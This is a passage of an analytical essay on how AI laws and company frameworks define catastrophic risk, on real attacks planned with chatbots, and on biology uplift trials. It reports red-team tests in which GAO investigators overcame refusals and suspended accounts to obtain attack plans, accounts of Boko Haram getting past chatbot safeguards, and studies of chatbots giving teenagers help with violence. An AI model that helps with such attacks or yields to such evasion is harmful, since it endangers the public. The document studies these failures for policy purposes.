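| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | OpenAI was rewriting it in August |
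| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed in one incident | $1 billion | The European code's four risks | New in May |
| Meta's framework | No number | No number | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | New version in April |

OpenAI's two thresholds differ by a factor of at least 40 in people and 200 in money. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said the older one remained the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a revision was under way, so this may change.

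OpenAI's newer framework mentions only deaths, but California's law also counts serious injuries. A gas attack that killed 10 people and blinded 200 would meet the law's threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may just be loose drafting, since OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as the law defines them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), also leaves out injuries when it summarises the threshold as "more than 50 deaths".

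### SB 53 clause by clause

SB 53's definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", which excludes dangers that nobody could have foreseen. "Material" presumably rules out negligible risks, but the law sets no minimum probability. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 100,000 people. That averages ten deaths a year. One company could defend calling this risk material because of the death toll, and another could defend dismissing it because of the odds.

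The risk must come from the company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. This wording is broad enough to cover a model that thieves copy from the company's computers and one that only its own staff use.

The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, but the law defines neither this phrase nor "serious injury". Contributing to more than $1 billion in property damage also qualifies, so a huge theft can be a catastrophic risk even if it hurts nobody. An engineer using STPA would list the deaths and the theft as separate losses because they need different tests.

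The harm must arise from a "single incident". The law sets no limit on how long the harm may take to appear, so one attack could presumably count even if its victims died months later. But the definition doesn't allow casualties from several attacks to be added together.

The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- It provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
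- It acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons clause covers a model that simply helps a human attacker. If the attacker uses a weapon that clause does not cover, an LLM-enabled massacre falls outside the definition, even if the attacker could not have carried it out without the model.

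Finally, the law excludes some risks, including those from lawful federal government activity and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The most important exclusion is for information that is publicly available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model. A company can therefore use this exclusion if its chatbot's answer also appears in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

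This exclusion puts the idea of uplift into law, though not very clearly. If a model collects facts from 30 scientific papers, arranges them in order and corrects the user's mistakes, every fact may be public while the finished guide is not. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggests that the guide should count. To explain the choice of listed conduct, it contrasts a search engine, which can point someone towards information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine the information and guide the user. But the exclusion refers to "information", and a company's lawyers could argue that the guide contains no information that wasn't already public.

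### Rules that work without a number

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly relies on the model's judgement, but it also contains a short list of things Claude must never do, whatever a user says to justify them. Four of these firm rules bear directly on large-scale harm. Claude must never:

- give serious help to anyone trying to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties;
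- give serious help to attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, or on critical safety systems;
- carry out cyber operations that are clearly meant to do harm and could cause substantial damage;
- take part in, or help with, an attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity.

Anthropic names mass-casualty weapons and harm to humanity as a whole in the same list, which suggests that a developer can name both. Other firm rules forbid Claude to undermine human oversight of AI or to help a group seize extreme and illegitimate power.

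The weapons rule sets no casualty threshold, and adding one wouldn't improve it. A chatbot asked about nerve gas can't tell whether an attack would injure 49 people or 51, and it should refuse either way.

The rules restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent attacks by others. They also apply only in flagrant cases, when Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks this quite likely. If an attacker hides the purpose of a question well, Claude has to rely on ordinary judgement, and Anthropic on its filters.

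OpenAI also decides whether a model has reached a risk threshold without estimating how many people might die. Its *Preparedness Framework* uses "severe harm" to choose which abilities to track, then sets thresholds for each one. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, placed OpenAI's Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

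A numerical threshold is more useful for deciding which incidents a company must report, because a regulator must be able to tell whether the company broke the rule. It also helps a company choose which dangers to study first.

### Three invented attacks

The differences between the definitions are easier to see in particular cases. Here are three invented ones:

- **The bombing.** A man plans an attack on a concert with a chatbot's help and sets off a conventional bomb, killing 20 people and seriously injuring 40.
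- **The hospital attack.** A criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious software, chooses the targets and disables the computers of several hospitals. Over the next four months, 120 patients die because of delayed operations and lost records.
- **The chemical attacks.** A group gets expert-level help from a chatbot to make a poison gas and releases it in ten cities over a year, causing 20 deaths or serious injuries each time.

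We assume the chatbot's help was essential in all three attacks. Most of the definitions describe risks or abilities, not past events, so the table shows whether each attack is the kind of outcome each definition covers.

| Definition | Bombing | Hospital attack | Chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No, because the bomb is conventional | No, because a person directed the attack | No, because each attack is a separate incident |
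| European code | Possibly, as a risk outside the four | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No, too few casualties | No, too few casualties | No, too few casualties |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | No, too few deaths and no matching category | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta's framework | No, because it is possible without AI | Possibly | Possibly |
| Claude's firm rules | No | Yes | Yes, if the gas could cause mass casualties |

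The bombing is the most troubling result, since it is probably what many people imagine when they hear about a massacre planned with a chatbot. None of the definitions clearly covers it. Claude would still refuse to help under its constitution, but through ordinary judgement. The California and New York laws leave the bombing out even though it easily exceeds 50 casualties. Lawmakers may have had a sensible reason, since the California committee wanted to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what earlier technology already made possible, and people have long made bombs without chatbots. But that reasoning is about bombings in general, and the man in this case needed the chatbot.

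Whether the hospital attack meets SB 53's definition depends on who was in charge. The same 120 deaths would qualify if an AI agent had chosen the hospitals and run the operation unsupervised. OpenAI's newer framework covers both versions because it includes models that make it easier for people to carry out large cyberattacks.

The slow deaths are hard to count because no death certificate will give "cyberattack" as the cause. Researchers would have to compare deaths at the affected hospitals with the number they would normally expect, which could take a year. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report after discovering a critical safety incident, and the RAISE Act gives it 72 hours after it reasonably believes one has occurred. Neither deadline helps much if nobody knows that more than 50 patients have died. The deaths may also not meet Meta's condition that effects be immediate or impossible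 to remedy, which OpenAI's older framework shares in similar words. Hospitals could save some of the patients by transferring them, so the harm is not wholly immediate or wholly impossible to remedy.

The chemical attacks cause 200 casualties in total but don't meet SB 53's threshold, which applies to each incident separately. A prosecutor might argue that the ten releases were a single incident because one group planned them together, but releases in ten cities over a year would be hard to call one incident. OpenAI's newer framework also refers to a single incident, but its definition of severe harm "includes" harm above 50 deaths without being limited to it, so OpenAI could choose to count the attacks.

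The law may still be of some use in such a case. After the first few attacks, a company would struggle to argue that a larger one was unforeseeable, and it would have to consider that risk in its assessments. But it might not have to report the attacks that had already happened.

### How 100 became 50

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. In the July 2025 version of its successor, a catastrophic risk had to involve more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By September, the threshold had fallen to 50.

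This looks like a stricter law, but the drafters changed other parts of the definition over the same two months.

| Part of the definition | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| What counts as one event | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "Single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model conducts one without meaningful human supervision |
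| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human supervision |
| Publicly available information | No exclusion | Excluded |

The July version would have covered more of these three cases than the enacted version does, even though its casualty threshold was higher. It would have covered the hospital attack, because the model assisted in a cyberattack that killed more than 100 people. It would probably also have covered the chemical attacks as a single scheme with 200 casualties. The enacted version covers neither. The bombing falls outside both versions, because 60 casualties were too few for the July version and the enacted version does not cover conventional bombs.

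It is unclear why the number fell. According to the committee's September analysis, the amendments narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The analysis lists 13 such changes, including dropping the requirement for independent audits, cutting the maximum fine and adding exemptions. The list doesn't include the change from 100 to 50, which broadened the bill. That change might have been a concession to the bill's supporters in return for the narrower wording, but this is a guess.

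New York's earlier threshold was 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Hunton's summary of the definition includes no single-incident condition, so New York might have counted all 200 victims of the chemical attacks before it adopted California's wording.

These laws probably set lower thresholds than OpenAI's older framework because the consequences of crossing them are milder. In California a company has to write assessments and send reports, which costs fairly little, so lawmakers can set a low threshold. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may have to delay a product or halt its development. A company has an obvious commercial reason to reserve those measures for larger disasters, though it may also be right to do so.

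### Harm below the line

Any threshold excludes harms that fall just below it. In a footnote to its older framework, OpenAI responds that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures address many smaller harms. This is a reasonable way to run a company, but outsiders can hold OpenAI only to what it has written down, and the framework's commitments apply to harms above the threshold.

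A legal threshold makes it easier to predict which events will be neglected. Suppose a chatbot gives a group expert-level help with a chemical weapon, and the attack injures only 45 people because the wind changes. California's law requires a report of harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The company could argue that no such risk had materialised, since fewer than 51 people were hurt. It could then keep quiet about the attack, even though regulators could learn nearly as much from it as from a successful one, just as aviation regulators learn from near misses.

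SB 53 partly avoids the problem. An incident is reportable if even one death or bodily injury results from loss of control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Deception by a model can be reportable before anybody is hurt if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The law therefore requires less harm to trigger a report when an AI system acts on its own than when it helps someone commit murder.

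The European code has a better rule for reporting. Companies must report a serious incident, normally within ten days, if their model directly or indirectly led to even one death. This would cover the bombing and each of the chemical attacks, provided that investigators established the link to the model. It would also produce more reports, many of them about cases where the model's role was slight or uncertain. The extra reports seem worth accepting, because a regulator can discard the weak ones and might otherwise never receive some that it needs to study.

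A legislature could combine the two approaches by keeping the 50-casualty threshold for risks that companies must assess in advance and requiring a report whenever a model materially contributes to a killing. Counting the casualties of related attacks together would also help, and California could do this by restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct".

### Who decides that a model "materially contributed"

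The developer is the first to assess a model's risk before release and to judge afterwards whether an incident is serious enough to report. It has a strong interest in finding that its model made little difference. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test, so two companies could use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same evidence.

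Officials can disagree with the company. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports, members of the public can submit their own, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident or breaks its own published policy. A court would then have to interpret "materially contribute", but only after an attack or a dispute over a company's documents. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules that might settle the meaning sooner. California's law provides for a yearly review of which models and companies it covers, but not of what counts as a catastrophic risk.

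The phrase is vague, but New York's earlier alternative would have been worse. The text the New York State Senate printed before the amendment counted harm by a human attacker only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" and the attack was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of them. Hardly any massacre is a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot, even if the chatbot supplied a step the attacker was missing. Read literally, that test would have excluded most of the attacks the definition was supposed to cover.

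"Materially contribute" seems to fall somewhere between LLM-involved and LLM-enabled. Checking train times is surely not a material contribution, while correcting a mistake that had stopped an attacker for a year surely is. A court could reasonably decide either way on cases in between, such as when a model saves a competent attacker two months or encourages one who is about to give up.

Investigators could narrow the disagreement by asking what the attacker had tried before using the model, which steps had failed, and whether the same help was available elsewhere. Specialists who don't work for the developer could grade the answers, as they do in uplift tests. They would need the chat logs, which the developer normally holds. If the attacker ran a downloadable model on a private computer, the developer may have no logs, and the police would have to recover them from the machine.

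Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to be cautious about what they say. A commenter on the online explainer *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worried that this would encourage companies to avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts. Another replied that large developers still have to publish their risk assessments, and the law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The worry has some merit after an attack, when a company's lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as possible about what its model contributed.

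## What chatbots have contributed to attacks and attack plans

People have carried out attacks after discussing them with chatbots, and several groups have begun to collect the cases. A chatbot was clearly involved in some of them, but nobody has shown publicly that an attack would have failed without one. In two widely reported tests, investigators posing as attackers got popular chatbots to answer requests they should have refused. It is still unclear how much those answers would help a real attacker.

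### Twelve plots

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *Tell me how to make a bomb*, an analysis of twelve violent plots that chatbots supported. It concentrates on Europe and North America and on plotters who used generative AI to prepare an attack, excluding those who used it only to make or spread propaganda. ICCT has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in the two regions since the start of 2025.

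ICCT's conclusion that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature" of terrorist activity seems a little strong for twelve plots across two continents in almost two years. Europol counted 58 completed, failed or foiled attacks in the European Union in 2024 alone. But twelve is probably an undercount, because ICCT can include only cases where the use of AI has become public.

Some of the evidence is also provisional. ICCT opens with the case of a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police say only that the teenager "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence" in possible planning. No attack took place, so nobody can know whether one would have succeeded, with or without a chatbot.

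Small Wars Journal (2025) draws on a second database, which covers plots and attacks in 2025 whose planners used AI. The planners used it to learn, to picture the attack and to refine their plans in conversation. Search engines have long helped with learning, but they can't discuss a plan with the person making it. If chatbots add much to ordinary attacks, these conversations are a likely reason.

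Both collections include only cases in which someone used AI, so they are poor evidence of its effect. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used them, even if the chatbots contribute nothing. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* cites a Pew Research figure that 64% of American teenagers have used a chatbot. If teenage attackers resemble other teenagers, police should expect to find some chatbot use in about two-thirds of cases involving them. Far fewer people ask chatbots about attacks, but someone who asks a chatbot about everything else will probably ask it about an attack as well.

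### Four attacks

Four attacks in 2025 and 2026 have become the standard examples. The table leaves the attackers out of the casualty figures.

| Attack | Killed | Injured | What a chatbot is said to have done | Involved or enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | 0 | 7 | Answered questions about explosives and about evading the police | Involved |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | 2 | 6 | Helped with planning | Involved |
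| School in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | 0 | 3 | Helped refine a manifesto and a plan | Involved |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | 8 | At least 25 | Gave guidance and emotional support, according to a lawsuit | Involved, and possibly enabled if the lawsuit is right |

A soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel just before the truck's contents exploded. Investigators' logs showed that he had asked ChatGPT for guidance on explosives, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. OpenAI said at the time that its model had given publicly available information and warned against illegal activity. HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* describes a decorated Special Forces soldier who used ChatGPT, apparently the same man. Someone with that training probably knew more about explosives than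 most people do. The explosion also did fairly little harm, so even if ChatGPT's answers were essential to it, they did not produce a deadly attack.

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. "Plan" could mean anything from checking opening hours to working out the whole attack. The accused gunman at Florida State University, a student, did not need a chatbot to get a gun, because he had access to the former service handgun of his stepmother, who worked as a sheriff's deputy.

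The Finnish attacker, a 16-year-old, spent months refining his manifesto and plan with a chatbot before he stabbed three girls at his school. All three survived. A knife attack requires no expertise, so he probably could have managed without the chatbot's advice. But the months of conversation may have kept him interested in a plan that he might otherwise have dropped.

The same possibility arises in the worst of the four cases, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a mining town in British Columbia. The shooter killed eight people at home and at a school, according to AFP's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. At least 25 more were hurt, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account eight months earlier over activity linked to violence. It didn't tell the police, because it saw no sign of "credible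 and imminent planning". The shooter then opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT.

OpenAI has disclosed the ban, and the Associated Press reported the second account. The rest is mostly allegation. The family of a girl whom the shooter critically wounded is suing OpenAI and claims that ChatGPT provided "information, guidance, and assistance". It also claims that the company had specific knowledge of long-range planning for a mass-casualty event, and that the chatbot had become the shooter's counsellor, confidant and ally.

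A person with guns needs little technical help to carry out a school shooting. If ChatGPT made the difference here, it probably did so by encouraging the shooter. If a wavering person would have abandoned an attack without a chatbot's encouragement, the attack is LLM-enabled, even if the chatbot supplied no useful information. A test that compares the quality of attack plans would not measure this effect.

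Tests that check only whether a model refuses would also miss the failure to keep a banned user out. OpenAI noticed the danger and banned the user, as a sensible safety rule requires, but the user came back. OpenAI has since promised the Canadian government that it will get better at detecting banned users who return. It is uncertain whether calling the police would have prevented the shooting. Canadian police said they had already visited the family's home several times, and had once seized guns there and later returned them.

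### Whether any attack reached 50 casualties

None of the four attacks reached the 50-casualty threshold in the California and New York laws. Together they caused about 51 casualties, counting every injury, however slight. Security Management cites the Las Vegas and Finnish attacks as proof that chatbots have already facilitated "mass casualty events", but those two attacks together injured ten people and killed no one except the Las Vegas attacker. Only Tumbler Ridge could be a mass-casualty event in the looser sense of dozens killed or seriously injured, and only if most of the injuries were serious.

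A bombing in India came about as close. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. The finding came from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet. The press at the time reported roughly 10 to 15 dead and about 20 to 30 injured, which also falls short of 50. Indian investigators said the cell included several doctors, who could presumably have found and understood technical texts by themselves, though medical training doesn't cover explosives.

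The attackers in all five cases used guns, a knife or conventional explosives. Like the invented concert bombing, these attacks would have fallen outside California's definition even if each had killed hundreds. Naming the kind of LLM-involved attack that has actually happened requires broader wording.

### Interviews with former Boko Haram members

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of chatbots comes from Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. Juelich dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026 in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026).

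The former members said both factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots before, during and after attacks, asking for help with weapons and tactics and for reviews of what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists came to the camps to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The factions also set up specialist AI units, which managed paid accounts and passed answers to commanders. A faction with such a unit can keep its skills when one member dies or defects, unlike a lone attacker with only a chat history.

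One interviewee said that the group's bombs became more powerful after it consulted AI. Another recalled that the group once sent 200 fighters into battle and lost 60, then learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. If the first claim is true, the group became able to do more harm. The second is less convincing, because a commander who has just lost 60 fighters may well think of sending fewer without AI.

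Some interviewees may have been repeating what they had heard, because lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves. Former members can describe only the models that existed while they were in the group. The study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

ICCT overstates the study's findings, citing it as showing how easily terrorist groups can get past "all guardrails". In the passage that ADF Magazine quotes, Juelich writes that users had got past "some safeguards". Former members said that chatbots refused some requests, and that it took training and outside help to deal with the refusals. This matters to developers because safeguards that force an attacker to find a trainer still do some good, especially against people who act alone.

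HSToday's account doesn't link AI to any particular massacre by Boko Haram. But if a language model has already contributed to an attack that killed more than 50 people, Boko Haram's war is a likely place for it to have happened, because the group had killed that many in single attacks years before ChatGPT existed. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, though the group's use of AI has so far involved only conventional weapons.

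According to ABC News, a leading company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning without quickly transforming terrorism. The Nigerian interviews fit this forecast fairly well, since the group seems to have become somewhat better at what it already did, which is serious because it kills so many people.

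### The school in Minab

One event in 2026 killed far more than 50 people, but it may not belong in this list. On 28 February, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek article from November, describes press reports that cite American officials. The reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part,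 if any, Claude had played in the strike.

So nobody outside the American government and its contractors can say whether the strike was LLM-involved, let alone LLM-enabled. A language model might have summarised the outdated intelligence, or it might have had no role in this strike.

The strike also differs from the other cases because a state was using the system as intended and, according to press accounts, the children died because of a mistake about the target. Teaching a chatbot to refuse terrorists would not have protected them. Up-to-date intelligence and officers with enough time to check each target would have protected them better. A loss worded as "more than 50 civilians die in a single event" would cover Minab whatever the model's role turns out to be, but "an attack that a language model helps to carry out" might not. A company that wants its list to include military mistakes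 should say so.

### The GAO's covert test

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four gave information that could help somebody plan and carry out an attack. The investigators tested each chatbot once, two on a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and two on an attack on the electrical grid, with the tasks assigned at random.

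Each chatbot took less than 12 hours to produce a plan. The investigators' requests triggered safeguards every time, including refusals and suspended accounts, but the investigators always overcame them. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, one of whom commanded a bomb squad. The published report leaves out the prompts and which chatbot produced each plan.

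The GAO says that the information "wasn't new" but that the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. If that is right, Amodei's argument that most violent people lack the patience for months of careful work would be less reassuring, and the police would have less time to notice the planning. But planning is only part of an attack, and a chatbot can't make shops sell the materials any faster.

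The figure of weeks or months is also an estimate, because the GAO didn't ask a second team to write the same plans with a search engine. The GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, ignored this warning when she said that a terrorist could leave with "a concrete playbook" in under 12 hours. Some terrorists probably could, but others might give up the first time the chatbot refused to help.

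According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), all four companies said their products had improved since the test. One company reviewed more than 300 of the GAO's prompts and classified about a third of the replies as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as attempts to steer the user towards something less harmful. This count leaves no room for harmful answers, yet the GAO obtained the harmful material it sought, so the two evidently judged some of the same answers differently.

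Anthropic said it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any one of them can fail. It also disputed the comparison between models, a fair objection because the chatbots faced different tasks and each had only one test. The overall result, four successes in four tests, is also less decisive than it may sound. If each test had only an even chance of succeeding, all four would still succeed one time in 16. The GAO has shown that determined investigators could get such plans from these products, but not how often they would.

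### CCDH's test of ten chatbots

CCDH's study, done with CNN in November and December 2025, used simpler methods on more chatbots. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tried 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. In each conversation, two messages suggested that the user had violence in mind and two more asked for practical help. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* gives the total as 720 responses, or 72 for each chatbot.

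The chatbots gave usable help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence only 12% of the time. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97% of them. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 responses and discouraged violence in about 55 (76%), so in at least six it apparently discouraged violence without refusing the request. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, encouraged violence seven times.

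Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, while OpenAI and Google pointed to newer models. Character.AI referred to the disclaimers it shows users. Google also told AFP that its own review of a newer Gemini model had found no "actionable" information beyond what is available in a library or on the open web.

Google's objection is a good one if the question is uplift, because CCDH counted an answer as help even if anyone could have found the same information online in a minute, and many of its questions were of that kind. But CCDH was also testing whether a chatbot notices that a user has just talked about wanting to hurt people. A librarian who has heard a boy talk about killing his classmates shouldn't help him plan it, even with books that anyone can borrow. The study is fairly strong evidence on that question. Most of these chatbots failed an easy test, and Claude's results suggest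 that the others could have done much better.

The results of tests like these depend heavily on scoring. Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related prompts to 27 AI models. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed the organisation's safety test. ICCT, describing a test by the same organisation, says that a third of the models gave answers that would help terrorists. Both figures could be right if a model could fail without giving useful help, or if they come from different rounds of testing.

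### The missing comparison with a search engine

None of these cases or tests compares attackers who have a chatbot with similar attackers who have only a search engine, so they can't show how many attacks chatbots add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 plotters use a chatbot and 20 of them carry out an attack. If 18 out of 100 similar plotters would have done so with only a search engine, the chatbot added two attacks. If only five would have, it added 15.

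Researchers could partly estimate what chatbots contribute by comparing real plots in which somebody used a chatbot with plots from the same years in which nobody did, and checking which got further and killed more people. This comparison could overstate chatbots' usefulness if careful planners are more likely to use every tool available, and understate it if chat logs help the police catch plotters.

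Such a study would need access to the conversations, which is difficult to get. HSToday's article on the counterterrorism blind spot says the data sits on companies' servers and that counterterrorism authorities have no established legal framework for obtaining it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, much of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own statements and from a lawsuit against it. Both sides have an interest in how much the chatbot appears to have contributed.

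For now, the lack of a proven LLM-enabled attack is only weak evidence that chatbots are harmless. The attackers in the public cases mostly chose weapons that people had used for decades without chatbots, so a chatbot was unlikely to be essential. A chatbot could make a much bigger difference with a weapon that few people know how to make. Controlled trials like Amazon's can test whether it does.

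## Whether language models could help cause far larger death tolls

Guns, knives and home-made bombs rarely kill more than a few dozen people at once. An attack that killed thousands or millions would most likely be biological, because an infectious disease keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Researchers have tested in a laboratory how much language models help novices with related work, but the models they tested are now about a year and a half old.

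### How an uplift trial works

Like Amazon's test, a laboratory uplift trial compares novices who have a language model with novices who have only the internet, but it has them do practical work rather than write plans. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so neither group is likely to be much more able from the start. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so both groups attempt a harmless task that needs some of the same skills, and graders check the results against a standard set in advance. Someone still has to judge how well success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

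If 10 out of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 20 out of 100 succeed with a model, the uplift is twofold.

Most early trials were small and graded only written plans. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 comparison of 15 teams that found no significant uplift and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 gave a 2.5-fold uplift. They also list two early laboratory studies, with eight and ten participants.

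### The largest laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. They were given goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

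Of the 153 participants, 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Four of these 77 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had no models (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial can't rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few people finished that, even if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The people with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues chose the combined analysis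 after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that AI probably had no large effect on whether novices finished the core tasks, which seems right for the models and users tested. But the trial measured only part of what an attacker would need. The researchers supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

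### Better answers without better experiments

Models of the same generation helped novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Novices who used models were 4.2 times as accurate as those who didn't (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores.

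The comparison with experts is a little unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI. The researchers also randomly assigned only the 47 participants with scientific or technical backgrounds, while the other ten alternated between working with and without models. Neither weakness is likely to explain a fourfold difference.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why this advantage might disappear in a laboratory. Some skills are easier to watch than to read about, and both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using the right technical terms, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this too, since models working alone often scored higher than novices using them.

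Real experiments are also messier than test questions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* noted that tests built from published charts and images may miss the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked AI agents what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that even professional scientists, who use AI heavily, get less help from it in the laboratory.

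The models of 2025 also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study by researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, re-examined the trial's chat logs and laboratory notebooks. It looked at how people chose materials for one of the core tasks, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

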